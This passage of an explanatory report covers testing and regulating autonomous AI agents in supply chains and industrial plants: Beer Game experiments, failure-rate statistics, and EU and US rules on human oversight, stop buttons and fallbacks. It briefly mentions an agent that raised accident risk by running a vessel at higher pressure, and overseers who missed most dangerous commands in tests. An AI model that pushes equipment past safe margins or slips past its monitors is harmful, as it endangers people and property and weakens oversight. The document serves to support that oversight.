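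Deliveries take weeks, so players order for the future, and this magnifies small changes. Suppose customers go from buying 4 cases a week to buying 8. Each player wants two weeks of sales in stock or on order, and assumes demand will stay at the level of the latest order. The retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 8 more to raise its stock from 8 to 16. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 16, so it orders 16 + 24 = 40. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 112 and the factory starts to brew 328. The next week the retailer needs only 8, and everyone else has far too much. This growth in order swings along the chain is the bullwhip effect.

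### Language models against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models. They compared the models' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams, and cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers performed similarly.

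Older models did badly. In a 20-week game, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost $7,093 on average, more than twice the students' $3,207, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cost $11,743. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the ordering rules in over a quarter of cases. Newer models did much better. GPT-5 mini cost $2,142, a third less than the students. The best result, about 80% below the students' average, came from Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with a budget cap and access to current customer demand. (The paper's detailed table gives this model a different name, Qwen2.5 3B.)

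The models look better against the students' average than against a typical team. The 11 teams in that average had costs ranging from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735, and seven of them beat GPT-5 mini's average. But Qwen's best set-up, at $652, beat every team.

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three newer models, keeping customer demand and the instructions the same. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

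| Who decided | Average cost | Most expensive run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The paper puts the students' average for this longer game at $6,739, but the six teams it counts average $6,239. With so few teams, either figure is a weak benchmark. The variation is a more important finding than the costs, which may be out of date because these models are small and well behind the best of late 2026.

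### Why identical games turned out differently

The retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences were larger closer to the factory and grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It persisted even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the models' own decisions must have caused it.

A simplified model of the supply chain shows how small inconsistencies grow. Each agent orders enough to reach a stock target, which is θ weeks of forecast demand plus a random error. The forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ. From one stage to the next, the variance that these errors cause is multiplied by at least

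Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ),

and each agent adds errors of its own. With a target of three weeks' demand and a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If each agent's target varies with a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders vary by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 7.5. The model lets orders be negative, which a real supplier would not accept, so it explains the pattern better than the exact size.

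To reduce the variation, Long and colleagues asked the models the same question 10 or 100 times per order and used the most common answer, but the variation remained. They conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, for example because they overreacted to shortages or ignored goods already on the way. Using the most common answer removes random errors but not a mistake that most of the answers share.

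### Further training and a budget cap

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains with randomly generated demand. The software played several games at a time and compared the costs that followed each decision with the average for the same player and week in the other games. If that average was $400 from that week on, training made a decision followed by $300 in costs more likely and one followed by $500 less likely.

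Training cut the average cost by 40% and halved its variation. The most expensive run after training cost $1,353, less than the average run before training. Demand fluctuated randomly during training, but the test used the game's standard demand, which jumps once from 4 to 8 cases. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to a different demand pattern, but testing on one pattern can't show how well it would handle a festival or a failed supplier.

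The training worked only when the four players shared one model that learned from all their experience. When Long and colleagues trained four separate models, each on its own player's costs, the result was worse than with no training. This is a serious obstacle in practice because the four players are usually different companies, which don't normally share their costs.

The budget cap, which needed no training, limited each agent's spending to twice the total customer demand. It cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive run by 45%. But the researchers knew the total demand in advance. A company would have to estimate it, and a cap based on a low estimate could cause shortages.

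Good results in one supply chain position may not carry over to another. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-week Beer Game 240 times in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, varying how independently they told one agent to act. More independence went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the effects for the factory and the wholesaler could have been chance. The simulated supervisor approved every request, so the experiment doesn't measure what a competent human supervisor would have added.

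### Rare runs that an average hides

One student team ran up a cost of $208,920 in the 20-week game. Long and colleagues left it out as an anomaly. Including it would have raised the students' average from $3,207 to about $20,350. Leaving it out gives a better picture of a typical team, but a company choosing an ordering system needs to know that such a run can happen.

Rare losses may also not occur during the test. Suppose an agent saves 200 euros in 99 months out of 100 and loses 30,000 euros in the other. On average it loses 0.01 × 30,000 − 0.99 × 200 = 102 euros a month. But a 30-month trial has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of including no losing month, and the agent would then seem to save 200 euros every month.

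The same problem limits what 30 games can show. Even if the games were independent, up to about 9.5% of further games could cost more than the trained model's worst run. A test report should therefore give the number of runs, the average, and the worst runs with their causes.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that gives this result a 5% chance:

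p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

An agent that completes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10 failures a day at 1,000 decisions a day. A good shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of failure-free trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures at 1,000 decisions a day |
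|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000 days |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Whether 10 failures a day is acceptable depends on the action. Ordering ten surplus boxes of packing tape is a nuisance, but wrongly switching off a chiller ten times could destroy the servers. For such actions, the company has to keep the limits on the agent and the fallback however well the tests go.

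### Why simulated trials count for less

The calculation assumes that each trial is a fresh, independent sample of the agent's real work. Simulated trials are usually neither. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 scenarios, each repeated 30 times. An agent that copes with a scenario once will probably cope with it again, so the repeats add little. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

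300 ÷ (1 + (30 − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19, and the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Running 300 different scenarios once each would be much better evidence.

Even then, all the scenarios come from one simulator and share its omissions. The Beer Game has no stolen stock, fraudulent suppliers or public holidays, so running more games can't show how an agent would handle them. Failure rates can also be higher in simulation than in real operation. Deb and Krishnan chose their 50 scenarios from 200 candidates, dropped those that were too easy to separate good decisions from bad, and deliberately included many with several problems at once. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often they would matter in an ordinary year.

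Live trials aren't fully independent either. The cooling-plant agent makes 288 decisions a day, but decisions made on the same day share the same weather and equipment. If a whole day counts as one trial, 300 trials take ten months. A test that long would probably include a hot summer, which a test of 300 decisions over two mild days would miss.

### Retesting after a change

A record of 300 successful trials applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs in the Beer Game by 70%, but another new version could just as easily raise them.

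Small changes to the instructions can also affect an agent's performance. Long and colleagues replaced the goal "minimize total costs" with the more specific goal of minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. They call the effect negligible for newer models, but in their detailed results costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen. GPT-5 mini's runs varied enough that its increase could be chance, but Qwen's is hard to dismiss.

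An aid that helps one model may not help another. In Long and colleagues' experiments, a five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but newer models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from a stock-ordering benchmark. The benchmark's best published strategy shows the model a conventional formula's recommendation before each order, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same with the recommendation (0.560) as without it (0.559).

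When the model or prompt changes, engineers need to repeat every test that depends on the agent's judgement. They can shorten this work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and examining those where the results differ. If the new version passes, it can run beside the live system and then take over, with its authority narrowed again for a while. Tests of the emergency stop, the safety layer and the fallback controller remain valid as long as nobody has changed those parts. A company that uses a model over the internet should specify the exact version, so that the supplier can't replace it with one the company hasn't tested.

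### How logistics firms limit their agents

Logistics companies already let agents act alone, mostly on decisions that are easy to correct. MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports a survey of nearly 2,000 supply-chain professionals by MIT and Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems. Agents moved inventory without human approval in 51% of the uses respondents described, and corrected data in 42%. They could make commitments to customers in 22% and financial decisions in 12%. About three-quarters of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, so few companies have a long record to judge by.

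FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* describes an agent from the start-up Chain that books lorries for freight brokers. The agent negotiates within price limits set by the broker and passes the load to a person when the negotiation goes outside them. Brokers generally keep people involved with valuable or hazardous freight. Chain measures its early customers against a goal of automating 20% to 40% of routine loads.

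C.H. Robinson, a large US logistics company, has widened its agents' work step by step. Its agents for missed pickups phone carriers and decide what to do next. They started with small and midsize customers. They now automate 95% of checks on missed pickups, and unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%, according to FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem*. In a press release, C.H. Robinson says its price-quoting agents began in 2025 with part-container sea freight for customers in the US and Canada. They have since added full containers, air cargo and four more regions, and have issued over 80,000 quotes. Their work for customers in China is still a pilot, and agents have only begun to handle sea-freight bookings.

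The company's broadest claim is harder to assess. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reports that the company's technology handles 92% of the shipments in its fourth-party business, which manages customers' whole logistics networks, but the figure doesn't measure how often people step in. A newer component studies the results and adapts the system's logic, and an executive says it can repair faults before anyone notices them. Each adaptation is a new version that needs its own test, ideally an automatic one on recorded shipments. Thomas O'Connor of the research firm Gartner told the magazine that AI in the sector is at the "peak of inflated expectations".

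Other firms have ruled out letting AI make some decisions on its own for now. Josh Medow runs Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical goods. He told TechTarget that he doesn't expect to use AI autonomously where many parties are involved, such as when a delayed flight means finding another carrier and informing the customs broker. Mercury does use a chatbot to answer its coordinators' questions. The first version failed because it drew on outdated files, and the company rebuilt it from a smaller set of checked documents.

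Much of the autonomy companies talk about is still only planned. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 57% of respondents expect AI to make or carry out more than a quarter of their warehouse decisions by 2028. TechTarget reports that the chemicals maker Hexion plans six uses of AI in purchasing over 18 months.

### The cost of waiting

Hexion's head of procurement, Gael De Martelaere, argues that a company that waits until AI is fully vetted will fall far behind a competitor. Brad Forester of JBF Consulting warns of the opposite risk, that a wrong decision leaves shelves empty and brings penalties for missed deliveries. A company can compare the risk of waiting with the risk of a wrong decision.

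Suppose the stock-ordering agent would save 3,000 euros a month. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would cost 100,000 euros before anyone noticed, and another month of testing would find such a flaw half the time. The extra month prevents an expected loss of

0.1 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 5,000 euros,

which is more than the 3,000 euros in lost savings, so the company should keep testing. If the month reveals nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3%. A second month would prevent an expected loss of only about 2,600 euros, so the agent can start work.

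Command limits can justify starting sooner. If a spending limit capped the loss at 20,000 euros, even the first extra month of testing would prevent an expected loss of only 1,000 euros, so the agent could start at once within that limit. It would save money while the company gathered evidence from real orders. Waiting may also cost less than the full 3,000 euros, because software that only gives advice can already save money, as it did at Evonik Oxeno.

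The weak point of this calculation is the 10% chance of a flaw, which nobody can measure before the agent has a record. At 30%, the first month of testing would be worth 15,000 euros. The calculation also treats every loss as money, but a larger saving doesn't justify a shorter test when a mistake could injure someone.

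## What laws, standards and official guidance require

The law may require precautions regardless of cost where a mistake could injure someone. Legislators wrote few of these rules with AI agents in mind, so a company has to work out which ones apply based on what its agent does, what the agent controls and who operates it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands | When it applies | What escapes it |
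|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Risk management, records, human oversight, a safe way to interrupt the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Most agents that only save money or energy, and older systems whose design stays the same |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery, and companies that substantially modify it | Safe control systems, and remote supervision of self-driving machines | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 | Agents that only handle business records |
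| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | A risk management policy | Since 2025 | AI that makes no "consequential decision" |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Nobody | Human responsibility, points for intervention, a way back to non-AI control | Voluntary | Any company that chooses to ignore it |
| Functional-safety standards | Companies whose regulator or contract requires them | Evidence that protective functions are reliable enough | Already in use | Agents that cannot affect a safety function |

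### How a system becomes high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess that product. Regulated products include lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment. This applies whether the supplier builds the software in or sells it later as an update or a remote service. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include recruitment and critical infrastructure.

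Both routes depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the supplier specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Advertising can therefore change an agent's legal status. A supplier that advertises the cooling-plant agent as a way to prevent fires has declared a safety purpose, even if its customers only want to save electricity.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of the draft guidelines, a company can't avoid high-risk status by adding human approval or by splitting the work between agents. Human approval doesn't change what the system is for. If one agent detects a dangerous pressure and another closes the valve, the two count as a single system.

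The Act calls a system's supplier the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, declare that it meets the requirements and register it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A large company that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

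Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can become a provider without selling anything, if it builds an agent for a high-risk purpose or uses a general-purpose AI tool for one. A plant operator that connects a general language model to its safety valves would then have to produce the full set of documents and assessments, which is much harder after the system is finished.

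### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first date is 16 months later than planned. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

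The standards may still be late. By May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, European standards bodies had opened drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management for public comment, but were still preparing most of the others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are delayed again.

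The Act covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union applies this rule to each type and model, so a supplier that sells the first copy of a high-risk plant agent in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

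An agent may not stay exempt for long. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, and the Beer Game experiments showed how much a new model can change an agent's decisions. That is a good argument for treating a new model as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle the point. A supplier that wants to keep the exemption also has a reason to leave an outdated model in place.

European Union law already requires companies that use agents to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the risk class. The measures must take into account what the staff already know and how they will use the system. The EU softened this duty in July 2026, and companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

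### The critical-infrastructure category

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold:

- The supplier intends the system as a safety component.
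- The system helps to manage or operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- A member state has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law on resilience.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include both data-centre services and district cooling in the listed infrastructure. But if two data centres ran the same agent on the same equipment and only one had the designation, only that one would be in the high-risk category. The designation reflects how much society depends on a service, which is a sensible basis for deciding where to focus regulation but a poor guide to the danger for a technician standing next to the equipment.

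The condition also creates a problem for suppliers, because a critical entity doesn't have to tell them it has been designated. The Commission suggests that the entity can demand high-risk compliance in its purchase contract. A supplier could also build every copy to the high-risk standard, but customers who don't need it would pay more.

### Does an agent that only saves energy count?

Under the definition that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them, whatever its purpose.

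An agent that only optimises cost or energy does not meet the purpose test, because the regulation's introductory text excludes systems intended "solely" for functions such as performance optimisation and automation. Such an agent can still be a safety component because of the consequences of its failure.

The Commission's draft guidelines on regulated products use two home energy-saving systems to illustrate when software is a safety component. One adjusts the combustion in a gas appliance, and it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software fault could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. The other plans heating around a household's habits. It is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave people cold or raise their bills. The danger must also be more than a theoretical possibility, and purely financial loss doesn't count.

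This puts the stock-ordering agent outside the definition, because ordering 4,000 units instead of 400 wastes money but endangers nobody. An ordering agent could still be high-risk because of its other tasks. Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, also handles hiring, which Annex III covers.

The cooling-plant agent is harder to classify. A fault could overheat the servers, and the definition covers damage to property. But the draft guidelines define the term more narrowly for critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald explains that a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, so one that only optimises performance, efficiency or cost does not qualify. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, includes AI that controls a data centre's fire alarms but excludes AI that predicts network load.

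The examples for roads and electricity are less consistent. The Commission includes a system that controls traffic lights because a malfunction could cause collisions, even though it names better traffic flow as a key advantage. It excludes software that analyses traffic flow but can't directly change the lights. These road examples seem to distinguish systems that act from those that advise, but the Commission also includes software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions, while excluding similar software that helps an operator check anomalies.

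Whether separate equipment provides the protection is a better guide. The Commission excludes an AI system that helps optimise a grid by forecasting demand because other equipment handles the core safety functions. It excludes software that predicts gas-pipeline maintenance for much the same reason. The table applies this reasoning to the invented agents and to some of the Commission's examples.

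| System | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-ordering agent | No | Its mistakes cost money |
| Household heating planner | No | A fault causes discomfort or higher bills |
| Gas combustion optimiser | Yes, if a fault could cause fire or poisoning | The danger counts even though the purpose is to save energy |
| Data-centre fire alarm control | Yes | It protects people and equipment directly |
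| Cooling-plant agent with independent overheating protection | Probably not | Other equipment prevents the damage |
| Cooling-plant agent without such protection | Uncertain | A fault could destroy property, but the agent's purpose is to save energy |

If this reading is right, companies have a useful incentive to install independent protection, because it reduces both the danger and their legal burden. But the agent that ran a vessel at a higher pressure made an accident ten times as likely without touching the separate trip, and because of that trip, the agent might not count as a safety component.

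Companies shouldn't rely on this reading alone, because the Commission published its draft guidelines two months before the new definition became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

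For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it runs. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
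- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The last requirement rules out some simple stop-button designs. If the cooling-plant agent counted as high-risk, a button that only closed its program could leave the hall close to its temperature limit, and one that cut power to the pumps would let the hall overheat. A button that handed control to the fallback controller would be safer.

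Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each of a plant agent's actions, so a company may monitor the agent instead. It sets no time limit for stopping the system and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. This flexibility makes sense in a law that covers both recruitment software and water pumps. But a provider could give operators a clear screen and a working stop button, and they could still miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is "effective" oversight.

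The Act is also less specific about fallback controllers than about stopping. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, but mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one possible way to achieve this. However, it is hard to see how a cooling plant could reach a safe state without something to take over.

### The Machinery Regulation and remote supervision

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027, before either of the AI Act's new dates. It mainly binds manufacturers, but a company that substantially modifies a machine, even purely digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse could become legally responsible for the design of its modified vehicles if it connected an agent to them in a way their maker hadn't foreseen, and this created a new hazard that required extra protection.

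The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. This definition covers many warehouse vehicles. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect nearby people and obstacles.

Where remote supervision is relevant, the regulation allows the supervisor only to start or stop the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and the protective devices are operating. The machine must send the supervisor complete and accurate information about what it is doing, and alert them when a situation needs intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

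In the warehouse with 40 vehicles, moving a vehicle to a safe position could mean clearing an escape route after a fire alarm. The requirement to see the area is sensible, because a vehicle that starts moving again could hit someone. However, smoke might block the cameras, so the vehicles may need to clear the route without waiting for an order. The regulation sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise, though 40 alerts at once would overwhelm anyone.

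Other rules in the regulation resemble command limits. If a machine changes its own behaviour, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. An independent body must assess any machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Until then, machinery with high-risk AI would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering human oversight, quality management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

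Manufacturers benefit from having one set of rules and one assessment. But nobody yet knows the exact wording of the rules, and a vehicle designed in 2026 may still be on sale well beyond 2028. Until European bodies write AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act, though most of those aren't finished either.

### Montana's two texts

Montana considered a much more specific duty and then dropped it. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also would have required them to have a plan, with a fallback, for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year.

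The Montana Legislature enacted only a duty to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

| | Introduced text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to disable the AI | Required | Not required |
| Fallback | Required, with a plan for continued operation | Not required |
| Annual test | Required | Not required |
| Timing | From the start of AI control | Policy due after the AI system is in use, with no deadline |
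| AI systems covered | Any that controls critical infrastructure | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |

The enacted text doesn't define "consequential decision", and it exempts systems for narrow procedural tasks. The operator of an agent that adjusts a pump's setpoint could argue on both grounds that the law doesn't cover the agent. The act contains no penalty for failing to write a policy, and a plan that a company has already prepared under federal rules satisfies the requirement.

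Reasonable arguments support the looser version. Some equipment needs commands far faster than a person can give them, so a literal return to "human control" could be impossible. Conventional controllers would have to take over under human supervision, and the introduced text didn't make clear that this would be enough. A small water company might also struggle to keep staff trained to run everything by hand. A policy lets each facility choose measures that suit its equipment, and a recognised framework can change without a new law.

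But the bill as introduced already allowed for some of this. It gave operators a reasonable amount of time and required them to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause. A plant, by contrast, can have a policy even if nobody there can switch the agent off. The annual test would probably have been the most valuable part, since fallbacks and operators' skills can decline unnoticed. A clearer bill could have kept the test and accepted conventional automation as the fallback.

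The change may also affect future rules. Both versions allow state and local government to restrict the lawful use of computing only where the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The introduced text listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as such an interest, but the enacted text replaced it with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana city could still defend a shutdown rule, but it would have to argue that the ability to shut down AI is a compelling interest even though the legislature removed it from the list.

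### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. It could still matter if a customer or insurer writes parts of it into a contract.

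The agencies advise operators to ask whether a plant needs AI at all and to consider established technology first. They say people remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. An operator therefore can't pass that responsibility to an agent or use the agent's decision as an excuse.

They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If AI does change control logic, operators should create points at which a person intervenes. The agencies suggest three kinds of trigger, which could work like this for the cooling-plant agent:

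- **A safety threshold:** The hall reaches 25°C, so the agent needs approval for any further increase in the setpoint.
- **A different sensor:** A second thermometer disagrees with the first by more than a degree, and the agent waits until someone has checked both.
- **A change of state:** A chiller switches off, so an operator has to confirm the agent's next command.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to conventional control when the AI's output is no longer safe or good enough. The guidance gives no numbers, because the right ones differ between plants. The owner of the cooling-plant agent might switch to the conventional controller after two unexplained temperature alarms in a day, or after a month in which the agent used more electricity than that controller would have. The agencies want a plant's existing safety and incident procedures to include plans for bypassing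 or replacing a failed AI system, so that staff don't have to improvise.

The agencies' strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. A language-model agent could still propose an energy-saving setpoint within fixed limits while separate equipment protects the plant. It should not decide whether a high pressure reading justifies a shutdown, or whether an operator may bypass a trip.

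The agencies recommend that operators ask suppliers which AI features a product contains, whether it can run without a permanent internet connection, and how to switch the AI off. A plant needs to know before an incident whether its controller depends on the supplier's cloud. The purchase contract should also require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action.

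Governments have since begun to write guidance for agents in general. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is also voluntary. It advises companies to restrict an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deployment and to define when a person must approve an action. The framework suits the stock-ordering agent better than the joint guidance does because it isn't specific to physical equipment.

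### Functional-safety standards

Standards for protective equipment predate learned models and suit them poorly. The general standard, IEC 61508, requires engineers to specify what a safety function must do and show systematically that the software does it. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at any safety integrity level above the lowest. The joint guidance notes that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that most international AI standards are written for ordinary office and internet systems.

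ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed the mismatch in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report sorts AI by how it relates to a safety function. The highest level is AI that makes decisions within the function, such as a learned model that decides when to shut down a machine. Further down is AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly. The lowest level is AI that can't affect the function because engineers have separated the two.

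It also sorts AI models into three groups by how well engineers can check them. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first group. The second needs additional methods, such as more testing and monitoring during operation. For the third, no known set of methods provides enough assurance. A small learned model with a few inputs may belong in one of the first two groups, but a large language model is much harder to place there.

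A technical report contains no requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC began work on a follow-up, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements. In 2024, ISO published a separate specification on AI and safety for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

The classification is useful even without certification because it covers the case the AI Act's definition could miss. The agent that runs a vessel at a higher pressure might look fully separate from the trip, but it indirectly affects the trip by making it act more often.
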